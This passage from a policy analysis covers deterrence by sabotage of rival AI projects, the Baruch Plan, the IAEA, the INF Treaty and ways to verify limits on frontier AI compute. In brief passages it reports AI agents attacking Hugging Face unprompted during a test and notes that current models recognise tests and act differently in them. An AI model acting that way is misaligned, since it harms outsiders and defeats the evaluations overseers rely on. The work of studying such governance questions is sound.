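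They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but have never specified how destructive it would have to be. Even so, no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Vague legal terms such as "reasonable" restrain people in much the same way.

The power grid example is less helpful than it looks, because if the grid failed, everyone would know that something terrible had happened and only the American response would be uncertain. With an AI project, Washington and Beijing could disagree about whether anything had happened. Laws that use the word "reasonable" work because a court decides what it means, but no court could settle their dispute in time.

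MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Those activities are easier to see and leave more time to respond. But such a line would also delay useful AI, a delay that Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid.

### Doing damage that lasts

Sabotage is more likely to delay an AI project than to end it. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so they can resume from an earlier copy after an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. The chips for a large AI effort may be in several places, with different designs and operators, which makes them harder to disable together.

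A project that needs 12 months of work and loses three months' progress every five months will still finish in two years. MIRI's analyst saw something similar in two exercises where people played out a future race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both projects slowed down but kept going.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of an attack gives a state little incentive to stop its AI programme. A state that stops loses the programme, which is roughly what it would lose in the attack, so it might as well carry on and hope to keep it.

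This can be put as a formula. Let *V* be what a state would gain from dominance, compared with stopping. Let *C* be what it would lose in an attack beyond what it would lose by stopping, and let *p* be the chance that sabotage defeats the project. The state is better off trying whenever

*p* < *V* / (*V* + *C*)

If *V* is 10 and *C* is 1, sabotage has to succeed more than 91% of the time to deter the attempt. If *C* is close to zero, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, almost no success rate is high enough. The attacker can raise *C* by threatening other things the state values. If *C* rises to 5, the required success rate falls to about 67%. But that would mean threatening the wider hostilities at the top of the ladder, and so threatening punishment as well as prevention, which MIRI considers more dangerous.

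Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort protecting itself, which leaves less for research, and it might choose methods less likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. These are real benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that mutual threats of sabotage slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But slowing a project achieves less than deterring it, and a state that fears for its survival may not be content with a delay.

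*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that projects would also need to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals, but insecure enough for a rival state to see inside them and interfere. A company would probably struggle to maintain that level of security for long, especially since AI itself is good at finding and repairing security flaws.

### Keeping the response limited

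If AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call that situation dangerously unstable. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think conventional weapons could reach the data centres, which are too large and too hot to bury easily. Whether conventional weapons would be enough depends partly on the aim, since stopping one training run takes far fewer strikes than disabling a country's AI industry, and partly on how widely companies spread their chips.

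An attack on even one American data centre could start a larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. That would limit the harm but also make an attack more tempting. Mueller mentions the opposite measure, putting likely targets near civilians so that an enemy expects a stronger response.

The victim of a small attack may not know who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the expectation of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. They are right about discouragement, but they also want early attacks to communicate growing displeasure, and an anonymous attack communicates very little. A company might mistake it for a technical fault, or a government might blame the wrong country.

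Threatening to retaliate in kind may not stop a country that is behind from attacking. In Mueller's chess analogy, the loser of an AI race might gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If China expected to lose, it could accept the destruction of its own project in exchange for destroying the American one. The larger the American lead, the more reason China would have to attack.

Mueller also notes that China may not want to attack. It could let the Americans do the expensive early research, steal the results and try to use them better. Sabotage would then interrupt research that China was hoping to copy.

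Mazarr and his colleagues think the worst outcome would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with growing suspicion. Root (2026) models the rivalry as a game between the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version, the two countries would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first makes the situation less stable. The prospects for cooperation improve only when Root includes growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals.

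Root's result supports Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that states will turn to sabotage. It gives less support to their hope that sabotage will keep the peace, because the countries in the model carry out attacks instead of being deterred by the threat of them.

### A balance that keeps moving

Nuclear deterrence could stabilize because a country that can certainly destroy its enemy's cities gains little from twice as many warheads. AI has no point at which further gains stop mattering, since a more capable model can do things the last one could not and may help build the next. On this view, AI offers no stable balance of power. A red line drawn around today's models would need redrawing within months. As algorithms improve, developers can also reach a forbidden level of ability with fewer chips, in places that are easier to hide. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy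 is wrong* makes a related game-theoretic criticism, arguing that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium and so invites miscalculation.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this. They expect MAIM to hold off dangerous projects only "for some years", until states can move to a system they can verify. MAIM has to last long enough for governments to negotiate that system while each side prepares to attack the other.

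Mazarr draws a more hopeful conclusion from constant change. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly, with great ability in some fields and little in others. No single day would then bring decisive superiority, so neither country would have a compelling moment to attack. He also cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. He would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, improve their intelligence about it, and make their societies and data centres harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to be able to ride out whatever happens, without trying to win the race or slow it.

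Kreps thinks the danger lies in approaching AGI slowly, because that prolongs the period in which neither side knows what the other can do. She would rather reach AGI quickly and fairly openly, and use it to help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. Competitors have little reason to be so open, and she admits that a state that reveals its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival does not.

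Mazarr's plan is vulnerable to recursive self-improvement, which, if it works as Amodei fears, would make the steps larger and the time between them shorter. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, while Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and defend them. A government cannot go far with either approach without giving up the other.

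The nuclear balance may be more durable than either plan assumes. James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would make a disarming first strike possible, points out that nobody could rehearse one. The attacker's plan would have to work the first time, against submarines, decoys and launchers that move at random. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a smuggled bomb. If leaders believed Fearon, they would have much less reason to attack a rival's data centres. But as Mueller says, they will act on what they believe, and even a false belief that a rival is about to become invincible could start a war.

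### What MAIM implies for a race

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, nobody can safely win a race to superintelligence, because a country's rivals have more reason to attack the closer it gets to winning. Tighter security around a national project would give them even more reason to attack, as Katzke and Futerman also argued.

This argument would hold even if every warning about AI escaping human control were posturing and superintelligence obeyed its owners perfectly. China would still have a reason to stop a project that could give the United States permanent dominance, and a stronger one if it believed the project would succeed. Statements like President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins could persuade Beijing to risk sabotage.

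If sabotage is unreliable, countries again have an incentive to race. Mazarr notes that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike, so each would have a reason to hurry and to hide its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that this is a reason to make sabotage more reliable. It is also a reason to agree on limits, which they hope the threat of sabotage will eventually help enforce.

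Sabotage that works only some of the time may be the most dangerous case, because it would frighten countries into protecting and speeding up their projects without convincing them to stop. Stuxnet and the two exercises that MIRI describes suggest that this case is also the most likely, though they are limited evidence. An American government that wanted to race under those conditions would have to plan for attacks on its data centres as well as for the dangers of the AI it was building.

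## From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA: international control of nuclear technology

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under international control. If other countries had accepted, there would have been no nuclear arms race to win. The offer failed within months. Governments didn't set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1957 or agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until 1968. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean this later and much weaker system.

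### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out how international control might function. Acheson was Byrnes's deputy, and Lilienthal had run a large public power company. A group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer did the technical work for them and finished it in March.

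The consultants' plan in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* starts from the view that a promise not to use atomic bombs would be worthless and that adding inspectors would not help enough. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, which can be used in bombs. If every country ran its own reactors and promised not to misuse the plutonium, inspectors would have to guess at the owners' intentions, and each country would suspect its rivals of cheating.

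They proposed to take the "intrinsically dangerous" work out of national hands. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run every uranium and thorium mine and every plant that made material for bombs, and would conduct all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run safer power reactors under licence. The authority would supply these reactors with "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these negotiations and their lessons for AI, notes that no such fuel is technically possible, though people believed it was at the time.

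International ownership would make inspection much easier. Where countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out where the ore goes. If only the international authority may mine it, any other mine is a "red light", as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report puts it, and inspectors don't have to prove what its owner plans to do. Similarly, a ban on all AI training runs above a certain size would be easier to check than a ban on training AI for harmful purposes.

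The authority would also do its own research, because the consultants expected an agency that only policed to fall behind and fail to recognise new dangers. The plants that separated uranium 235 at Oak Ridge were enormous and used a great deal of power, but the consultants warned that this was "not a law of nature". Modern centrifuge plants are far smaller and use a small fraction of the power, which makes them easier to hide.

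The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If a government seized the ones on its territory, everyone would know, and other countries would have facilities of their own. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the UN, thought a country that seized a plant might make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. So even if the plan worked as intended, it offered about a year's warning of an atomic attack.

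The order of the steps caused the most trouble. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that the authority first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. The United States would hand over its plants, bombs and weapons research later, on a schedule to be negotiated. It would share theoretical knowledge early and practical knowledge of bomb-making late. Meanwhile its plants would stay where they were, so if the plan collapsed halfway, the Americans would still be ahead. The consultants did not think they were giving away much, because they expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years anyway.

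### Baruch's penalties and the veto

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch adopted most of the consultants' plan but returned mining and refining to private industry and added punishments. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, the consultants had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

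Baruch addressed the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences that would carry fixed penalties: having or using a bomb, having material fit for one, seizing the proposed international authority's property, obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. America would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

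Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto the punishment of any country, including itself. Baruch argued that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and wanted to abolish the veto for atomic violations.

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty and built bombs, only war or the threat of it would be an effective response, and no veto could prevent other countries from going to war. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same point publicly that September. But Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he could hardly compromise on it.

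### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed almost the reverse. Countries would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their bombs within three months. Two UN committees would oversee the exchange of information and compliance, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building.

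Each side's plan required the other to give up its best asset first. Wallace told Truman that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, America's ignorance of their atomic research and of their uranium. Baruch's plan began with a survey that would have exposed Soviet resources. The Americans could then have abandoned the plan, keeping all their bombs and knowing better what to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

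In February 1947 Gromyko called the American proposals "one-sided" and said they were meant to secure a monopoly, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He argued that a full control system would take time to design and that a ban on atomic weapons should not wait for it. The following month he objected that a control authority would interfere in a country's economic life, as reported in the newspaper article *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (Papers Past). This was a reasonable worry, since the authority would have owned plants on Soviet soil and the Soviets expected Americans to dominate it.

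Soviet records suggest, though, that a fairer plan would have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin then let Molotov add permanent international inspection to the Soviet position. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either.

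At the end of 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could block them in the Security Council, so the Baruch Plan went no further.

### What the failure shows about AI

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. Stalin's determination was one. Another was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet atomic plants were, and the Soviets feared an attack on those plants. Growing quarrels over Europe and Iran made both governments less willing to take such risks.

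American support for the plan was also weaker than it looked. The military wanted the bomb to make up for the Soviet Union's much larger army. Most officials didn't think more than about ten years ahead, and many were sure the United States would stay ahead in an arms race for at least that long. In 1948, General Groves called the comparison between the two countries' industries an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviets tested their first bomb the next year. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

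American officials who expected to stay ahead in nuclear weapons saw little reason to bargain when they had the most to offer. Americans who think a lead over China in AI makes an agreement unnecessary are making a similar bet, but with a much shorter lead.

Some people who despaired of an agreement wanted to use force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed bombing the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, also argued for threatening war. Truman's government did not try this, partly because the public was tired of war and the military lacked the means. At the end of 1947 the military had 13 atomic bombs and little idea what to target.

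Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. They think that would have taken something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military equality between the United States and the Soviet Union. But they warn against concluding from this one case that international control always fails, since one large shock might have changed the result. The case also shows that a government can seriously consider a very radical plan when a technology frightens it enough. The State Department was working on international ownership of uranium mines within six months of Hiroshima.

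Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons to expect international control to be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. AI is already valuable to the economy, its military usefulness has no obvious ceiling, and nobody has seen it destroy a city. But today's great powers know much more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that these powers' interests conflicted less.

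### The bargain of 1968

Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. Governments took roughly this path. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to help countries use nuclear energy peacefully, and in 1957 it opened as the IAEA. According to the historian Röhrlich in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Eisenhower also wanted to make a risky technology respectable, draw attention away from its military side, and shape the postwar order.

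The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had tested a bomb before 1967 and may keep their weapons. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the IAEA check all their nuclear material.

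In return, every member has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the more advanced countries promise to help the others with it. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Compared with the plans of 1946, the treaty requires very little. Countries and companies keep their mines and reactors, and the five powers keep their bombs and their vetoes. Yet in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today only nine do. The treaty isn't the only reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced that it was leaving.

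The countries without nuclear weapons have kept their side of the bargain better than the five with them. Members review the treaty about every five years, and the last three conferences failed. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) explains that the May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each deadlocked over a single regional dispute. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds members still divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the bargain.

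### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA's inspections resemble a financial audit. A country keeps records of the uranium and plutonium in each part of each plant and reports them to the agency. At regular intervals the plant's operators work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Inspectors check the figures by counting, weighing and taking samples. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether someone has opened a container.

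At an ordinary power station this works well, because fuel arrives and leaves in large, numbered assemblies. It is harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and its operators can measure to within 1%, they could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, even if none had been stolen. Inspectors at such plants therefore also have to watch what the operators do.

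Even perfect accounts cover only the material that inspectors know about. The IAEA's great failure was in Iraq, where inspectors in the 1980s regularly visited the declared material and found it in order while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. The outside world learned how large the programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then asked countries for the right to visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, note that bomb materials have distinctive signatures, so even tiny traces can expose secret work.

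One of the agency's clearest successes was also in Iraq. In March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month and found no such programme either. The inspectors were right about Iraq when others overestimated it, as Americans had overestimated the Soviets during the missile gap. But their report didn't stop the war, because the American government did not believe it.

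North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspectors did detect the violation. In 1992 they found that the country's plutonium did not match its own account, but nobody made North Korea comply, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can only report a violation to the Security Council, where the veto Baruch objected to still applies. Afina and Lewis counted Iran as a success "thus far" in 2023, two years before Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

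### The calls for an IAEA for AI

According to Röhrlich, Sam Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported a similar agency for AI. Demis Hassabis later did the same when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer.

Their proposals differed. Klyman and Piliero report in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that Altman also suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power stations and can order unsafe ones to close. The IAEA mainly checks that governments are keeping their commitments. A country could have either kind of oversight for AI without the other.

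Calling for an AI equivalent of the IAEA is also easier than specifying what its inspectors would examine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the more detailed answers, based partly on the nuclear system. Because compute is the nearest counterpart to enriched uranium, the proposed inspectors would track chips. Governments would keep a global register of chips, sellers would verify their customers' identities, and auditors would review supply chains and the records of what each data centre had computed.

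Regulators have discussed a threshold of 10^25 total calculations for a training run and another of 10^20 calculations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, so inspectors who came once a year could miss many forbidden runs.

Auditors could instead try to account for all the computation, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each do 10^15 calculations per second. Running continuously for a year, it could do about 3 × 10^27 calculations. If the auditors could not account for 1% of that, the missing amount would be about 3 × 10^25, enough for three training runs at the limit. A plutonium plant poses the same problem, but inspectors there can sample residue, and a calculation leaves none. The auditors would depend on records that the data centre's owner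 could falsify, unless the chips themselves recorded or limited their use. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose such chips but say that not all of the technology is ready.

The thresholds would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before.

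The consultants' 1946 warning that a mere police force would fall behind also applies to AI. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, three people relied on a copy of one of the suspect models to read most of the evidence. An international agency would need its own compute and its own experts, whom it would have to hire away from companies that pay extremely well.

### A general-purpose technology

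Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the IAEA is the wrong model altogether, and they give three reasons.

AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas governments care most about one use of nuclear technology, the bomb. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so strict controls on nuclear technology disrupt relatively little of the economy. The same controls on AI would affect banks, hospitals and most other businesses.

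Horowitz and Kahn also describe the nuclear system as an "export cartel" and argue that a cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn think chips don't, because people smuggle them and China is learning to make its own.

The third reason is that an outdated AI model is only somewhat less useful than a new one, whereas even a crude, outdated atomic bomb transforms a country's position. Many countries can therefore do most of what they want with free models slightly behind the frontier, and an agency that watched only the frontier would miss most of the uses that matter.

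These are good arguments against trying to control AI as a whole, but they are weaker against an agency that inspects only the largest training projects. The IAEA is also selective, since its safeguards cover uranium, plutonium and thorium but not the radioactive cobalt that hospitals use to treat cancer. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that superintelligence might give whoever built it a lasting advantage, as the bomb did, though they call the idea "ambiguous and unproven". The disagreement is largely about whether the danger comes mainly from a few frontier projects, which inspectors could visit, or from millions of people using ordinary models, who are too many to inspect.

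Critics who expect the second kind of danger would copy other institutions. Horowitz and Kahn suggest copying the bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. Afina and Lewis would have a regulator approve AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. They would also have an international panel collect evidence, as the UN's climate panel does. Klyman and Piliero would limit what states do with AI. They cite an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that required their navies to announce dangerous manoeuvres in advance, and suggest that countries could similarly announce large training runs.

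Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2026 for regulating the dangerous uses of AI, as governments did with industrialisation. Countries passed laws about boilers, factory work and poisons, and they banned chemical weapons while leaving people free to make fertiliser. They never put the steam engine or the chemical industry under an international authority. This approach suits any harm that people cause by using AI, and it would spare nearly all developers from inspection.

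But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when nobody was using them for anything dangerous. A law regulating uses would have applied too late. It would also do little about a model whose weights are already public, since a government can prosecute people who misuse the model but can't recall the copies. For these dangers, somebody has to check the model before its developer releases it, and in some cases before the developer tests it.

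### Companies, copies and disagreement about the danger

Private companies also control most AI. Klyman and Piliero cite a count in which companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. This makes an agency harder to set up but doesn't rule one out. Private companies own many of the reactors that IAEA inspectors visit, and the treaty makes their governments responsible for the companies' compliance. AI companies have more to lose from inspections, though, because inspectors could learn a new training method that may be worth billions of dollars, while a reactor's design is seldom much of a secret.

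A more serious difficulty is that software is easy to copy. Moving a reactor across a border is a large and visible operation, but anyone with a model's weights can send them over the internet. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply strip the safeguards out of an open model. An agency could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but could hardly reverse it, whereas inspectors could confirm that South Africa and Iraq no longer had nuclear weapons programmes.

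Copying also weakens the treaty's bargain. Countries without bombs got access to reactors and fuel that they could not easily have made on their own. A country that wants AI for its schools and factories can already download a good Chinese model for free, so a promise of access would be less persuasive.

Governments also disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima had shown everyone what nuclear weapons do. The incidents of July 2026 are evidence that AI agents will attack outsiders without being asked, but they demonstrated the danger less clearly than Hiroshima did.

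Röhrlich thinks the usual story about Hiroshima is too simple. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and it took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear agency, the IAEA. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both described the bomb as a horror, but their negotiations over international control still failed. Countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty for many reasons, including access to nuclear technology and the wish to keep their neighbours from getting the bomb.

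So governments may not need to agree about the danger to accept inspections. A president who thinks fears of an AI takeover are a hoax could still want inspectors to tell him what China is building. The posturing claim gives him a reason to refuse limits on American AI, but it isn't an argument against getting information about other countries' AI.

### Who drew the line between peaceful and military uses

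Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military uses and that AI has none. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or extracted plutonium, but a model that helps chemists design medicines can also help a terrorist make nerve agents.

Röhrlich disputes the first half of this, writing that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have centred on where the line is, and that governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. The consultants had already written in 1946 that the dividing line "is not sharp and may shift", and Baruch wanted the authority to keep re-examining it.

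Uranium enrichment shows what she means. Most power stations run on uranium that is about 4% uranium 235, while a bomb takes about 90%. But raising uranium from its natural 0.7% to 4% is roughly three quarters of the work of reaching 90%, and the same centrifuges can do the rest, so nothing in the physics limits a 4% plant to peaceful use. The treaty doesn't mention enrichment, so Iran has claimed it as part of its right to peaceful technology, and the United States has disagreed. Klyman and Piliero's own example supports Röhrlich. They describe American agreements in which nearly 50 countries promise not to enrich, and governments would not need to negotiate that promise if the technology itself separated peaceful from military use.

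Negotiators could choose a boundary between safe and dangerous AI, as they did for uranium, and move it later. This answers the objection that AI can't have an international agency because it has no natural boundary. Röhrlich also observes that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, even though more foolproof ones were available.

But a negotiated limit is useful only if inspectors can tell when someone has exceeded it. They can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is and infer a good deal about its intended use. They can infer much less about how dangerous a model is from the amount of compute used to train it. An agency could test a model's abilities directly, but current models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

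Copying the treaty would also exempt the countries that matter most from compulsory inspection. The treaty requires inspections only for members without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers choose which civilian plants to open to the IAEA. A similar AI agency could require inspections in Germany and Brazil but not in the United States or China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models. It might stop other countries from joining the race, but slowing the race itself would require the United States and China to accept limits and let each other check compliance.

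## The INF Treaty and a verified AI slowdown

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. Under the treaty, each side destroyed a whole class of its missiles while the other's inspectors watched. In June 2026 Anthropic cited it as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology. The INF Treaty is a better model for a slowdown between the United States and China than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it put the same obligations on both superpowers.

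### How the treaty worked

The treaty banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the superpowers had never before agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals.

By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The Soviets had more of the missiles the treaty banned, and both sides eliminated all of them. Crews blew up the missiles or cut them in half. Each country could remove the nuclear warheads first and keep them, so the treaty did not eliminate bomb material.

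Each side first declared its missiles and the sites where it made or kept them. There were 133 sites in the Soviet Union and 31 in the United States. Over 90 days, inspectors visited every declared site to check the figures. The two governments then updated the figures every six months, and inspectors could arrive at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. In 13 years the Americans carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviets and their successors carried out 540. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at a former missile plant in the other country to make sure it was not producing banned missiles.

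Inspectors also had to tell a banned missile from a legal one without learning its secrets. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, but the two carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off.

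The short-notice visits covered only listed sites. Each country relied on its own satellites to find missiles anywhere else. The treaty forbade the other side to interfere with those satellites or hide missiles from them.

### Seven years of talks

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit targets throughout Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to offer negotiations and to deploy 572 new American missiles in Western Europe starting in December 1983. Talks began in autumn 1980, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's history of the treaty. The Soviets walked out in November 1983, and no talks took place in 1984.

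The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In October 1986 the Soviets accepted intrusive inspections in principle. The Americans presented a draft treaty with full verification rules in March 1987, and President Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December. The agreement took seven years, but the two governments settled the detailed inspection rules in the last nine months, once both leaders wanted a treaty.

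The INF Treaty gives some support to building first and negotiating later, because the Soviets agreed to give up the SS-20 only after the American missiles had arrived. But NATO had offered from the start to trade its missiles away, while the proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI included no such offer to China.

### How the treaty ended

The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but the right to inspect expired in May 2001. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729.

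In 2018 Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had cheated. The treaty allowed Russia to test a missile from a fixed launcher at ranges beyond 500 kilometres if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. He said Russia did this and also tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at a shorter range. Each kind of test was legal, but together they let Russia develop a banned weapon.

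Russia first denied that the missile existed, then admitted that it did but denied that it could fly that far. It also accused the United States of putting launchers in Europe that could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty had a commission where the two sides could argue, but no one to rule on who was right. President Trump also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019.

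American intelligence detected the missile even though inspections had ended years earlier. But detecting a violation did not make Russia give up the missile.

### The nuclear limits that remain

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) explain in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still binds both countries but doesn't cap their arsenals.

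The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported in August that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a while, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared at the Shenzhen summit in November that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and they announced no talks on reductions. China has always refused to discuss three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

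### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, argues that AI systems may soon be able to design their own successors. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. The essay says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, so that safety research and society could keep up.

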